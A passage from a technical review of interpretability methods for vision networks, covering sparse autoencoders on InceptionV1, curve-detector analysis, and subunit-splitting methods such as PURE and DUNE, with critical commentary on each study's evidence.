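The expectation of zᵢzⱼ is the fraction of inputs on which both atoms are active, multiplied by the average of zᵢzⱼ on those inputs. Suppose one pair of atoms overlaps by 0.5 but is active together on 0.1% of inputs, while a second pair overlaps by 0.05 but is active together on 10%. If the activation strengths are similar, the second pair interferes ten times as much.

Costa and Tolooshams found that, in sparse autoencoders trained on a language model, designs with tightly constrained encoders reduced overlap mainly among latents that were active together. Less constrained designs could compensate for such overlap by adjusting their biases or encoder weights. The patterns were similar in autoencoders trained on handwritten digits.

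This supports the general principle behind the car-and-dog explanation, but not the claim that it applies to InceptionV1, because the measurements describe the autoencoders' dictionaries. The same measure could test that claim more directly. If InceptionV1 mixes features to save units, features that share a unit should appear in the same patch less often than other equally common features.

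## Sparse autoencoders trained on convolutional activations (2024 onward)

Recovering features from superposition requires an overcomplete dictionary. By 2023, researchers were using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to learn such dictionaries from language models, and many of the atoms were easy to interpret. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied SAEs to InceptionV1, whose polysemantic units had been a major obstacle for the Circuits project.

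### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE turns an activation vector x into a code z and rebuilds the vector from the code:

z = ReLU(Wx + c)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

The first line is the encoder. The second is the decoder, whose atoms dᵢ make up the dictionary. Each entry of z is a latent, and the expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the number of units. Training adjusts W, c, b and the atoms together to minimize

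‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The second term is the L1 penalty. Gorton multiplied each latent by the length of its atom so that training could not lower the penalty just by making the atoms longer.

Top-k SAEs need no sparsity penalty because they keep only the k largest latents and set the rest to zero. Suppose four atoms of length 1, all at right angles to each other, match an activation vector with strengths 5, 3, 0.4 and 0.2. With λ = 1, the best code under the L1 penalty is 4.5, 2.5, 0 and 0, because the penalty subtracts λ/2 from every entry, stopping at zero. Top-k with k = 2 gives 5, 3, 0 and 0, so the active entries don't shrink. But because k is fixed, top-k would still discard the last two entries if the strengths were 5, 3, 2 and 2, and it allows as many latents for a patch of empty sky as for a crowded street.

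The same encoder runs at every spatial position, so each latent produces an activation map across the image, as a unit does. The encoder would be an extra layer of 1×1 filters if it were built into the network.

### Which positions to train on

Each image position supplies one activation vector for training. Mixed3b has a 28×28 grid, so the ImageNet training set yields about a billion vectors in that layer. Gorton sampled ten positions per image and trained each SAE on five billion vectors, counting repeats, in about 500 passes. That implies roughly ten million different vectors, or 1% of those available in mixed3b.

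Most positions in an image show background and produce only small activations. To save computation, Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, used only the ten largest activation vectors from each image.

Both shortcuts fit the dictionary mainly to strong activations. Oikarinen and Weng found that, in ResNet-50, most of a unit's total effect came from images that activated it less strongly. A dictionary trained on the strongest vectors may describe such images poorly, and the average error on those same vectors would not reveal this.

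Gorton also had to decide what to do about InceptionV1's parallel branches. She reasoned that each early feature would probably sit in the branch whose filter size suited it best, and trained on only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. This left the following dictionaries:

| Layer | Units used | Expansion factor | Latents | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 2 | 128 | 0.0000001 |
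| conv2d1 | 64 | 4 | 256 | 0.000005 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 4 | 768 | 0.000005 |
| mixed3a, 3×3 branch | 128 | 8 | 1,024 | 0.0000035 |
| mixed3b, 5×5 branch | 96 | 8 | 768 | 0.0000035 |

### Clearer versions of unclear units

To interpret a latent, Gorton optimized an image to activate it. She also divided the latent's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into ten equal intervals and looked at photographs sampled from each.

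The Circuits project had been unable to categorize unit 44 in conv2d1. The SAE split the unit's activity among several latents that respond to brightness gradients at various angles, to colour contrast and to striped textures. One of them, latent 196, seemed to detect a single kind of brightness gradient across its whole range.

The SAE could also split units that were already fairly clear. Unit 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. The SAE produced one latent for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur, both at the same angle.

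Gorton called the paper a very early report. She thought her examples represented a general trend but did not try to show this systematically, so the paper gives no figure for how many latents are monosemantic or how often a latent is clearer than the nearest unit. Such figures would be useful because a dictionary with four or eight times as many atoms as units gives a researcher many more chances to find a good example.

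### Curve detectors and the gaps between them

The curve detectors in mixed3b make a better test, because researchers can draw curves at any angle and don't have to judge what a set of photographs has in common. A tuning curve plots a unit's response against the angle of the drawn curve. For a curve detector, it is a smooth bump that peaks at the unit's preferred angle.

A radial tuning curve wraps this plot around a circle. Distance from the centre shows how strongly a detector responds, and each detector looks like a petal. Mixed3b has ten curve detectors, and their petals leave two large gaps and some smaller ones where no detector responds strongly.

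Gorton showed the same kind of drawn curves to her SAE. Some latents closely matched the known curve detectors, and others peaked in several of the gaps between them. She measured each latent's responses in standard deviations of its normal activity, which shows how unusual a strong response is.

These are the "missing" curve detectors of her title, and they illustrate what looking at single units can miss. The layer's information about curves at some angles is spread over units that nobody had classified as ordinary curve detectors. Anyone who had catalogued only the ten curve detectors would have concluded that the layer barely detects curves at those angles.

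### Unit 359 of mixed3b

Some of that information is in "double curve" units, which respond to curves at two very different angles. In Gorton's SAE, three latents accounted for most of the activity of one such unit, unit 359. Two were single-curve detectors, one for each angle, and the third was another double-curve detector.

Gorton suspected that the third latent, the double-curve one, was a failure of the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with larger L1 penalties. As the penalty grew, the maximum activation of the double-curve latent fell, while those of the single-curve latents rose.

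A three-unit layer shows why a penalty would do this. Suppose the first unit detects left-hand curves, the second detects right-hand curves and the third, like unit 359, detects both. A left-hand curve gives (1, 0, 1) and a right-hand curve gives (0, 1, 1). A dictionary with those two vectors as atoms needs one latent per curve. A dictionary with the three units as atoms also fits exactly but needs two latents per curve, one of which is a double-curve latent. The L1 term for one curve is 1.41λ with the first dictionary and 2λ with the second, so a larger λ more strongly favors removing the double-curve latent during training.

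This supports Gorton's explanation, but it also weakens the evidence. The penalty favours the first dictionary regardless of how the rest of the network uses the third unit. If later layers relied on that unit as a signal for "a curve at either angle", the double curve would be a real feature, and a stronger penalty would still remove it. The weights out of unit 359 could help settle whether the double curve is a real feature. If later units combine unit 359 with one set of curve detectors in some cases and another set in others, they probably use it as two features.

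### Features spread across branches

Gorton later found that her assumption about branches was wrong. She trained an SAE on all the branches of mixed3b together and measured the share of each latent's positive atom weights that lay in the 5×5 branch. The most concentrated latents had about 80% of their weight there and others had almost none, but many seemed to be spread over several branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the assumption happened to have the least effect on the features she had studied most closely.

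The latents from the single-branch SAEs are still valid descriptions of those branches, but a latent that looks polysemantic in one branch may be part of a clearer feature that includes units from other branches, which the SAE was not trained on.

In preliminary runs on later layers, mixed4e resembled mixed3b, while in mixed5b only a small fraction of latents were concentrated in the 5×5 branch. According to Bozoukov, Gorton's later work on mixed5b found interpretable features behind the layer's polysemantic units, as well as a circuit connecting mixed5a to mixed5b.

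Bozoukov studied the layers in between, mixed4a to mixed4e, with top-k SAEs trained on whole layers. Each SAE had 16 times as many latents as its layer had units and kept 32 latents active. Judging from the examples, the 5×5 branch seems to handle complex geometric shapes in mixed4a, animals in particular poses or positions in mixed4b, a mixture of these and more general animal features in mixed4c, and particular species in mixed4d and mixed4e. In mixed4d, colour features had much of their weight in the 1×1 branch.

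It is hard to tell how strong this specialization is. Bozoukov counts a feature in mixed4c as specialized because about 40% of its norm comes from the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 units. If "norm" means the length of the weight vector, a feature with equal weights on all 512 units would already get 35% of its norm from that branch. If it means the sum of the squared weights, the same feature would get only 12.5%, and 40% would be a clear preference.

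Bozoukov also traced a path through three layers. Two features in mixed4b, one for animals facing left and one for animals facing right, led to a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which led to features for white fluffy fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. To find each link, Bozoukov removed the activation vector most closely related to a feature, looked for the vector in the next layer that changed most, and matched it to the most similar atom. Removing an activation vector also removes every other feature at that position, so another feature may have caused the change in the next layer.

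### Group crosscoders

An ordinary SAE represents two curve detectors that differ only in angle as atoms with different directions, and has no way to encode how they are related. Gorton's group crosscoders build this relationship into the dictionary.

The name comes from crosscoders, which learn one code for several layers and rebuild each layer with its own decoder, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* replaces the layers with transformed copies of the image. The encoder receives the activation vector x₀ for the original image, and the decoder has to predict the vectors for all the copies:

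loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Here x is the list of vectors for every copy, and z is computed from x₀ alone. The method used a group of 32 transformations, consisting of 16 rotations in steps of 22.5° and the same rotations of the mirror image.

Each atom is a list of 32 vectors that describes how the layer responds as the feature turns. A detector for horizontal curves and one for vertical curves should have nearly the same vectors in a different order, which is why atoms from the same family clustered together in the paper's map. The method requires a known symmetry, though, and no rotation relates the cat faces and car fronts that unit 4e:55 responds to.

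### ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt

Gorton's studies of InceptionV1 show what latents respond to but do not change the network's behaviour. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) used an SAE to edit a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The SAE took as input the 512 channel averages just before the final layer, so each image supplied one sample and the latents were not tied to locations in the image.

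The encoder in *SALVE* also had no ReLU, so each latent was a weighted sum that could be negative. Without a threshold, the encoder could not suppress the false readouts that overlapping features cause in one another, so *SALVE* provides little evidence about whether SAEs can undo superposition.

For each class, Flovik picked the latent with the largest average value and used its atom to change the weights of the final layer. If cⱼ is the weight of unit j in the atom, each final-layer weight w from that unit becomes

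w × max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)

Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the latent. Suppressing the main "church" latent reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and barely affected the other nine classes. The network had classified a photograph of a church and a golf ball as a church, but either suppressing the church latent or strengthening the golf-ball latent changed the classification to "golf ball".

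Another latent responded to tower-like shapes in photographs of churches and old petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps and slightly raised it on chain saws. It had little effect on accuracy for churches, perhaps because the network could still use other features of a church, such as stained glass. This result is more informative than the church edit because the latent belongs to no single class and Flovik could not have predicted the effects from the class labels.

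The edits are weak evidence that latents are better building blocks than units. The formula scales the outgoing weights of whole units, using the size of cⱼ but not its sign. With α = 2, it completely cuts off a unit with |cⱼ| = 0.5, along with anything else that unit represents. Flovik also suppressed the church class about as well without a dictionary, using only the activation vector of one representative image. Flovik did not compare the edits with removing the best single units for each class.

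On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the latents were less distinct. One latent was strongly active for babies, boys and girls. Strong edits also affected more of the other classes. Flovik attributed this to the simple design of the SAE.

Other studies have applied SAEs to convolutional networks, including the work on adversarial images and brain scans. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an SAE on the last stage of a ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional design) that identifies types of aircraft. Unlike Flovik, Sharma kept the activation vector at each position separate.

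### What the reconstruction leaves out

As with any dictionary, an SAE's latents leave out whatever it fails to reconstruct, whereas a layer's units together carry all the information in the layer. Neither Gorton nor Bozoukov reported the reconstruction error of their SAEs on InceptionV1, and neither ran the rest of the network on the reconstructed activations, so it is unknown how much of those layers the latents cover.

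One reply is that a network can tolerate some error. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, tested this on DINOv3, a vision transformer, by rounding its activations more and more coarsely. Simple classifiers trained on the activations lost almost no accuracy until the rounding had removed about 20% of the variance. For depth estimation, the limit was about 10%. But rounding spreads its error over everything, while an SAE may reconstruct common features well and omit rare ones entirely, so the same total error could do much more damage to a few classes.

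Reducing the error may also make the latents harder to interpret. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) argues that, for a fixed number of active latents, the dictionary with the lowest error can have polysemantic atoms. An atom that merges two features, like the fur-and-wheel atom, saves a latent that the SAE can use for something else. The evidence comes from synthetic data and a vision transformer, but the argument applies to any SAE with a limit on active latents. PCA and NMF showed a similar conflict between low error and interpretability.

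### Dead latents

A latent is dead if it is never, or almost never, active. Once the encoder's sum for a latent is negative on every sample, the ReLU outputs zero and passes back no gradient, so ordinary training cannot revive it. Bozoukov mentions a language-model SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Dead latents do not distort the others, but they leave the dictionary with fewer working latents than its nominal size.

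Bozoukov used top-k and tied weights to reduce the problem. With tied weights, the encoder uses each atom to measure how much of that atom is present, so when two atoms overlap, the latent for one also responds to the other. In the two-unit layer of fur and wheels, a tied encoder measures fur with the weights (2, 1) instead of (2/3, −1/3). If the atoms have the same length, a wheel then gives the fur latent 80% of the value that it gives the wheel latent. Top-k still picks the right latent when only one of the two is present, but it may get the amounts wrong when both are.

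Bozoukov did not report how many latents survived, so the benefit on InceptionV1 has no number attached to it.

### Different dictionaries from different starts

An SAE's latents change with its random starting weights even when the network stays the same, which is a serious objection to calling them "the features of the network". The network's own units are fixed once it is trained.

Flovik tested this on the ResNet-18 by training ten SAEs with different random seeds. The latents differed each time, but suppressing the main church latent had nearly the same effect in all ten cases. This is reassuring about the edits, but the network was fine-tuned to separate ten classes and the SAEs were trained on its last layer before the class scores, so almost any dictionary should contain something close to a church direction. Mid-network features such as textures and parts would be a harder test.

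Archetypal SAEs are a proposed way to make the learned dictionary depend less on random initialization. They require each atom to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, or close to one. They were developed for large vision models, and the method does not by itself show that the network uses the stable atoms it finds.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account of why dictionaries vary between training runs. A feature that varies continuously, such as the angle of a curve, can be divided into latents in many equally good ways, and each random start may lead to a different one. On this view, the dictionaries divide the same family of features in different places. The paper presents this as a natural explanation, and a direct test would check whether groups of latents from different runs cover the same family.

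### Curves cut into pieces

The angle of a curve shows why an SAE splits a continuous family of features among several atoms. Suppose a layer represents the angle θ as (cos θ, sin θ), so that all the angles form a circle. Four atoms that point right, up, left and down can reproduce every point on the circle with a non-negative code. A point at 0° needs one latent, for an L1 penalty of λ. A point at 45° needs two latents of 0.71 each, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Adding an atom at 45° reduces that penalty to λ.

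Each additional atom placed in a gap lowers the penalty further, but by less each time. A large enough dictionary will therefore contain many narrow curve detectors even if the network has only one continuous representation of angle. Some of the latents that filled Gorton's gaps could have arisen this way.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several outcomes. In "capture", a small fixed group of atoms reconstructs the whole family, like the four atoms on the circle. In "shattering", each atom covers its own stretch. In "dilution", which lies between these, many partly redundant atoms are active at once. In a synthetic test with known shapes such as circles and spheres, top-k SAEs came closest to capture when k matched the complexity of the data, and did worse with more or fewer active latents. SAEs of five designs trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B mostly showed dilution. Bhalla and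 colleagues did not test convolutional networks.

Fel and colleagues did, with a dictionary designed for continuous families. Their block-sparse method groups the atoms into blocks and selects whole blocks instead of single atoms. The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ z_g D_g

where each z_g is a short list of numbers and D_g contains the directions of one block. Only the k blocks with the longest z_g stay active. The length of z_g shows how strongly the feature is present, and its direction shows which version of the feature it is. On the circle, one block of two directions represents every angle, and turning the curve turns z_g.

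On synthetic sums of such shapes, the blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for the latents of a top-k SAE. The test favours blocks because Fel and colleagues generated the data from the structure that the method assumes. On DINOv3, blocks of two to four directions described the activations most compactly. Part of the saving comes from having fewer active items to specify, since choosing 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, compared with about 239 bits for choosing 30 atoms out of 3,000.

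In InceptionV1, one block of 16 directions was active for curves at every angle. Fel and colleagues measured the block's contribution as they rotated a drawn curve through 360°, then split this signal into harmonics, which repeat once, twice, three times and so on per rotation. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second harmonic has the same value for a curve and its 180° rotation, which might explain why some curve detectors in earlier layers also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way.

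Fel and colleagues conclude from this that the separate curve detectors, both units and latents, are fragments of a single continuous representation. One block is enough to describe the curves, but this does not show that the separate detectors are a less accurate description. The ten curve units in mixed3b span only ten dimensions, so a block of 16 has room for all of them. Ten smooth tuning curves spread around the circle would also produce mostly low harmonics. They report that the pattern is far from random, but this does not rule out a set of ten ordinary detectors.

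How later layers use the curves would be more decisive. A detector for one angle is a useful component if a later unit uses curves at that angle, such as the top of a circle, but the block is the better description if later layers use the angle as a quantity. Later units may also differ in how they use the curves.

### Positions treated as unrelated

The SAE loss also does not depend on the layout of the image. Mencattini and colleagues point out that shuffling an image's activation vectors leaves the loss unchanged, as long as the codes are shuffled in the same way. The loss therefore does not favour one "grass" latent that covers a whole lawn over several latents that each cover scattered pieces of it.

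Spatial-SAE splits the code at each position into a smooth part and a local part. It predicts the smooth part from the neighbouring positions, and an added penalty encourages neighbours to agree. The local part describes what remains, such as edges and small objects. On synthetic data with known features, Spatial-SAE recovered the features better than an ordinary SAE in 96% of comparisons.

Mencattini and colleagues then tested the spatial SAE on DINOv2, another vision transformer, using photographs in which people had marked the objects and regions. For each category, they found the latent that detected it best and compared its score with that of a classifier trained to detect that category. The best latents reached 57.5% of the classifier's score in an ordinary top-k SAE and 65.4% in the spatial version. The spatial version's reconstruction was worse, mostly for fine detail. They consider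 this loss acceptable, although fine detail is what an early convolutional layer represents.

The Spatial-SAE experiments did not include a convolutional network. The problem Spatial-SAEs address probably exists there too, because neighbouring positions in InceptionV1 respond to overlapping patches of the image and so tend to have similar activation vectors. Training a Spatial-SAE on InceptionV1 would require a different sampling scheme from Gorton's, which takes ten positions scattered over a 28×28 grid and so will seldom include two neighbours.

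## Splitting one channel by what feeds it (2023 onward)

A sparse autoencoder replaces a whole layer with a learned dictionary and usually loses part of the activations. Since 2023, several groups have instead taken one polysemantic unit at a time and separated the cases it responds to, without changing what the network computes. The resulting parts, called subunits, are virtual if the method only sorts images into groups, and explicit if it builds them into the network, where a researcher can optimize images for each one or switch it off.

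### Different routes to the same unit

Most of these methods assume that different concepts reach a unit through different units of the layer before. Take a unit with weights (2, 1, 3, 0.5) on four upstream units. One image patch gives the upstream activations (1, 1, 0, 1) and another gives (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit's value is 3.5 for both patches, so its output cannot tell them apart. Multiplying each weight by the activation beneath it gives a contribution vector, which shows where the 3.5 came from:

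- first patch: (2, 1, 0, 0.5)
- second patch: (0, 0, 3, 0.5)

The first patch drives the unit mainly through upstream units 1 and 2, and the second mainly through upstream unit 3. If the patches show different concepts, clustering the contribution vectors should separate those concepts.

The car circuit in InceptionV1 fits this assumption. A dog unit in that circuit should get much of its activation from the car unit when it responds to a car, and from other units when it responds to a dog.

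But one concept can also produce several clusters. InceptionV1's dog-head unit has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, so its contribution vectors would probably form two clusters, although most people would say it represents one concept. The opposite failure occurs when an upstream unit already mixes cats with cars, because both then reach the later unit by the same route and fall into one cluster. Clusters of contributions show that a unit has several routes leading to it, but a person still has to judge whether those routes carry different meanings.

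### Clustering a unit's strongest images

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) introduced the earliest of these methods in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*. They looked at which other units in the same layer were active, rather than at upstream units. The team ran 130 images from each ImageNet class through Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1, and recorded the activations of a layer with 2,048 units near the end of the network. They then averaged each unit's activations over all positions to get one vector per image.

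For a chosen unit, they took the 100 images that activated it most and measured the distances between those images' activation vectors. They used agglomerative clustering, which starts with every image on its own and keeps merging the closest groups until the remaining groups are further apart than a set threshold. They then used k-means to sort the images into the resulting number of clusters. They removed outlying images and any cluster with fewer than five images left. The average activation vector of each remaining cluster, scaled to length 1, is its "concept vector".

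Unit 35 responded to apples, sports and, in three images, a net-like pattern. O'Mahony and colleagues left out the nets because there were too few images of them, and gave the unit two concept vectors, one for apples and one for sports. An image optimized for the apple vector showed round shapes with the hollow around a stem, and one optimized for the sports vector showed large green squares like playing fields. An image optimized for unit 35 itself showed nothing recognizable. Other units in the layer responded to pairs such as peacocks and vans, or toilet paper rolls and the faces of one breed of dog. Most of the units they analysed in the layer seemed at least somewhat polysemantic.

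Unit 1 responded to underwater scenes and to scuba divers, much like the turtle-and-diver unit that had puzzled Nguyen and colleagues. The method found two clusters for this unit at a distance threshold of 15, but only one at thresholds above about 17. The number of meanings it finds therefore depends on the threshold the user sets. O'Mahony and colleagues present this as a way to choose how finely to divide concepts.

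Eight people tested the concept vectors from the first eight units in the layer. On four questions, they had to pick out the image that came from a different vector, and all eight people were right every time. They also agreed with 97% of the labels they saw. No group saw the top images of the original units, so the test does not show how much the splitting helped.

The clusters also look cleaner than the unit's behaviour. For unit 35, only 52 of the top 100 images remained after outliers were removed. The apple vector is a direction in the whole layer rather than a part of unit 35, which is only one of its 2,048 weights. The vector describes everything the apple photographs have in common in that layer. The images in a cluster were far more similar to their concept vector than to the unit's direction, but this is almost guaranteed when the vector is the average of those images.

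### PURE

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, turned to the unit's inputs. For each of the 100 images that activate a unit most, they compute how much each upstream unit i contributed:

Rᵢ = aᵢ × ∂a/∂aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the upstream activation, and the second factor is the rate at which the unit's own activation a changes with aᵢ. For a simple weighted sum, this rate is the weight, so R is the contribution vector from the example above. K-means then sorts the 100 vectors into clusters, usually two. A new image goes to the cluster whose centre is nearest to its contribution vector. The subunits are virtual because the network stays unchanged.

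Dreyer and colleagues applied PURE to the last layer before the class scores in ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. In ResNet-50, it separated lipsticks from boars in one unit and printed letters from orcas in another. A third unit's clusters were more closely related, with white spots on dark round objects in one and white spots on bird wings in the other. Three of five randomly chosen ResNet-50 units looked polysemantic, and one of those seemed to have three meanings, so two clusters were too few for it.

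#### The CLIP-distance test

To compare PURE with clustering by activations, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that mattered to the unit and used CLIP to turn the crops into vectors. A good split should put crops with similar vectors in the same cluster and crops with different vectors in different clusters. They compared the average distances within and between clusters for three ways of sorting the images:

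- by PURE's contributions
- by the layer's activations, as O'Mahony and colleagues had done
- by the crops' vectors from DINOv2, as a near-ideal visual sorting

PURE separated the crops better than activations did in all three ResNets, at every cluster count from two to five. In ResNet-101, it separated them nearly as well as DINOv2 did.

A unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon suggests why. Some of its top images also contain aeroplanes or boats, which change the layer's activations but have little to do with this unit. Contributions exclude most of these changes, because they count an upstream unit only to the extent that it feeds the unit under study.

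However, part of the advantage may come from which parts of the image each method covers. The activations in this comparison describe the full image, while the vegetation may occupy a small part of it. An activation vector taken only where the unit peaks would also leave out some of the aeroplanes and boats. Dreyer and colleagues did not test that version, so their result does not isolate the benefit of going upstream.

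They also used CLIP to estimate how many units need splitting. When they sorted each unit's crops into two clusters, crops in the same cluster were somewhat more alike than the full set for most units in ResNet-50, but much more alike for only a few hundred of the 2,048. This suggests a smaller share of polysemantic units than the three in five from the random sample, but five units are too few to be conclusive.

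Judging a method by CLIP can go wrong, as unit 271 shows. The unit seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs, so a method that correctly keeps them together would score worse. PURE also failed when many of a unit's top images came from one class, such as lacewings, because their contributions were so alike that they formed their own cluster. Such a cluster may reflect the class common among the top images rather than a separate meaning of the unit.

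### Explicit channels from class labels

Virtual subunits can sort photographs, but a researcher cannot directly optimize an image for one or turn it off. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) made the subunits in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 explicit by changing the network's weights without changing its output.

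Their method starts from class labels instead of top-activating images. A unit counts as relevant to a class if it accounts for more than 3% of the class score in at least 75% of that class's training images. If a unit is relevant to two classes, they average its contributions over all the training images of each class. This gives two average contribution vectors, v₁ and v₂. They call the unit γ-polysemantic for the two classes if

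cosine similarity(v₁, v₂) < γ

and they set γ to 0.5. At that value, nearly all the pairs of classes they found had unrelated names according to WordNet, a database of word meanings. They picked all three thresholds by hand, so a different choice would give a different list of polysemantic units.

A γ-polysemantic unit becomes three new channels. In the four-weight example, upstream units 1 and 2 matter to the first patch, upstream unit 3 to the second, and upstream unit 4 to both. The new channels have these weights:

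- first concept: (2, 1, 0, 0.5)
- second concept: (0, 0, 3, 0.5)
- residual: (0, 0, 0, 0.5)

Both concept channels contain the shared weight of 0.5, so the network has to subtract the residual channel once. For the first patch this gives 3.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 3.5, the unit's original value.

Unit 1660 is relevant to "digital clock" and "cauliflower", and the cosine similarity of its two contribution vectors is 0.47. After the split, one new channel responded to digital clocks much as the original had and barely responded to cauliflowers, and the other did the reverse. An image optimized for the original unit mixed parts of clocks with cauliflower patterns. Images optimized for the new channels separated the two better, but faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock image, perhaps because both channels keep the shared weights.

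Hesse and colleagues then split every γ-polysemantic unit in the layer and measured the new channels on validation images, as a percentage of the original unit's activation:

| Images | First new channel | Second new channel | Residual channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

A channel can fall below zero because removing the upstream units that excite it for one class may leave mostly inhibitory ones. The near-zero residual means the shared weights add almost nothing on average. If the three channels reproduce the original exactly, each row should come to 100% after subtracting the residual, but the rows come to 105% and 104%. Hesse and colleagues do not explain the difference.

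The table shows that the split carries over to new photographs of the same two classes, but the test includes no other classes, so each channel may still have more than one meaning. A third thing that activates unit 1660 could activate either new channel, or both. The method also cannot separate two features that occur within one class, such as a car's wheels and windows. Hesse and colleagues expect it to work best in late layers, where features match class names more closely.

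### DUNE

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) keeps the explicit subunits but no longer needs class labels or a residual channel. For each unit, it collects the positions where the unit is most active across a large set of images. It then computes the contribution vector at each position and scales the vector to length 1, so that only the pattern of contributions matters, not their size. HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves out ambiguous points, sorts the vectors into clusters. Each cluster gets a representative vector, a weighted average in which clear members count for more.

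HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters for each unit from the data, whereas k-means needs it in advance. The number still depends on HDBSCAN's settings, including the minimum cluster size. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted these settings, or the number of positions, so that DUNE had about as many subunits in total as the sparse autoencoders they compared it with. The number of subunits therefore does not measure how many meanings a unit has.

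#### Dividing the weights

DUNE next divides each of the unit's weights among the subunits. With the weights (2, 1, 3, 0.5) and one patch in each cluster, the two representative vectors are

(0.87, 0.44, 0, 0.22) and (0, 0, 0.99, 0.16)

For each upstream unit, DUNE multiplies the larger of the two entries by a margin ρ, which is at most 1. If the result still exceeds the smaller entry, the whole weight goes to the subunit with the larger entry. Otherwise the subunits share the weight equally. With ρ = 0.5, the first two weights go to subunit 1 and the third goes to subunit 2. The fourth is shared, because 0.5 × 0.22 is less than 0.16. With more than two subunits, a weight can be divided among several of them while the rest get none. DUNE chooses ρ separately for each unit to make each subunit respond most to its own cluster and least to the others.

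| | Subunit 1: (2, 1, 0, 0.25) | Subunit 2: (0, 0, 3, 0.25) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patch | 3.25 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Second patch | 0.25 | 3.25 | 3.5 |

The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so their values add up to the original value for every input, including images that DUNE did not use.

This works only if the network adds the subunits before it applies the ReLU. Suppose the unit has a bias of −2, so its value for either patch is 1.5. DUNE divides the bias in proportion to the average share of the weights that each subunit received, which gives −1.25 to subunit 1 and −0.75 to subunit 2. For the first patch, the subunits' values are then 2 and −0.5, which still add up to 1.5. If each subunit had its own ReLU, the −0.5 would become 0 and the total would be 2.

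The next layer therefore receives the same number as before, and that number still does not indicate which patch was present. DUNE separates the ways a unit's value arises, but it does not change or describe how later layers use that value.

Any division of the weights that adds up to the original, even a random one, would reproduce the network perfectly. An exact sum is therefore also not evidence that the division is right, or that the subunits are more meaningful than the unit.

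### DUNE and learned dictionaries

Bağcı and colleagues ran their main comparison on DINOv2, a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network. They compared DUNE with principal component analysis, semi-NMF, seven kinds of SAE and a transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but learns to compute a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. DUNE and most of the other methods used eight times as many directions as the layer had units.

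Three scores measure whether the directions are meaningful. For the judges' rank, three models that accept image input compared the top nine images for each of two directions and selected the more coherent set. The C-Score is the average similarity among a direction's top 100 images, measured using the network's own activations. SIM@1 tests how well a single named concept predicts the direction's activation on new images, including weak activations. R², the share of variance that the method reconstructs, measures faithfulness, as does the network's accuracy when it runs on the reconstruction.

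| Method | Judges' rank (of 12) | C-Score | SIM@1 | Accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 9 | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Semi-NMF | 1 | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78.3% | 57.2% |
| Top-k SAE | 8 | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2% | 88.6% |
| Archetypal SAE | 4 | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 3 | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Transcoder | 11 | 35.8 | 17.2 | 79.7% | 82.2% |
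| DUNE | 2 | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% |

DUNE had the highest C-Score and SIM@1, with no loss of accuracy. It came second in the judges' comparisons, winning 67% of its comparisons against 78% for Semi-NMF, but Semi-NMF reconstructed little more than half of the variance.

However, the SAEs had a harder task. In most designs, they used about 20 active latents to describe each activation vector, while DUNE can use thousands of subunits at once. They also worked from the layer's 768 outputs, while DUNE had access to the 3,072 inputs that produced them. The transcoder had the same inputs as DUNE and still did badly, so access to the inputs is not enough by itself.

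Dividing the weights at random into the same number of subunits gave a C-Score of 35.7 and a SIM@1 of 13.4, close to the original units' scores. This control rules out the possibility that DUNE does better merely because it has more directions to choose from, and it is good evidence that the contributions contain useful structure. The effect of the clustering algorithm was less clear, since replacing HDBSCAN with k-means lowered the C-Score to 52.7 but raised SIM@1 slightly, to 35.6.

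#### The convolutional result

Bağcı and colleagues also tested one convolutional network, ConvNeXtV2-Base, and compared DUNE with the four SAEs that had done best on DINOv2:

| Method | Judges' rank (of 6) | C-Score | SIM@1 | Accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
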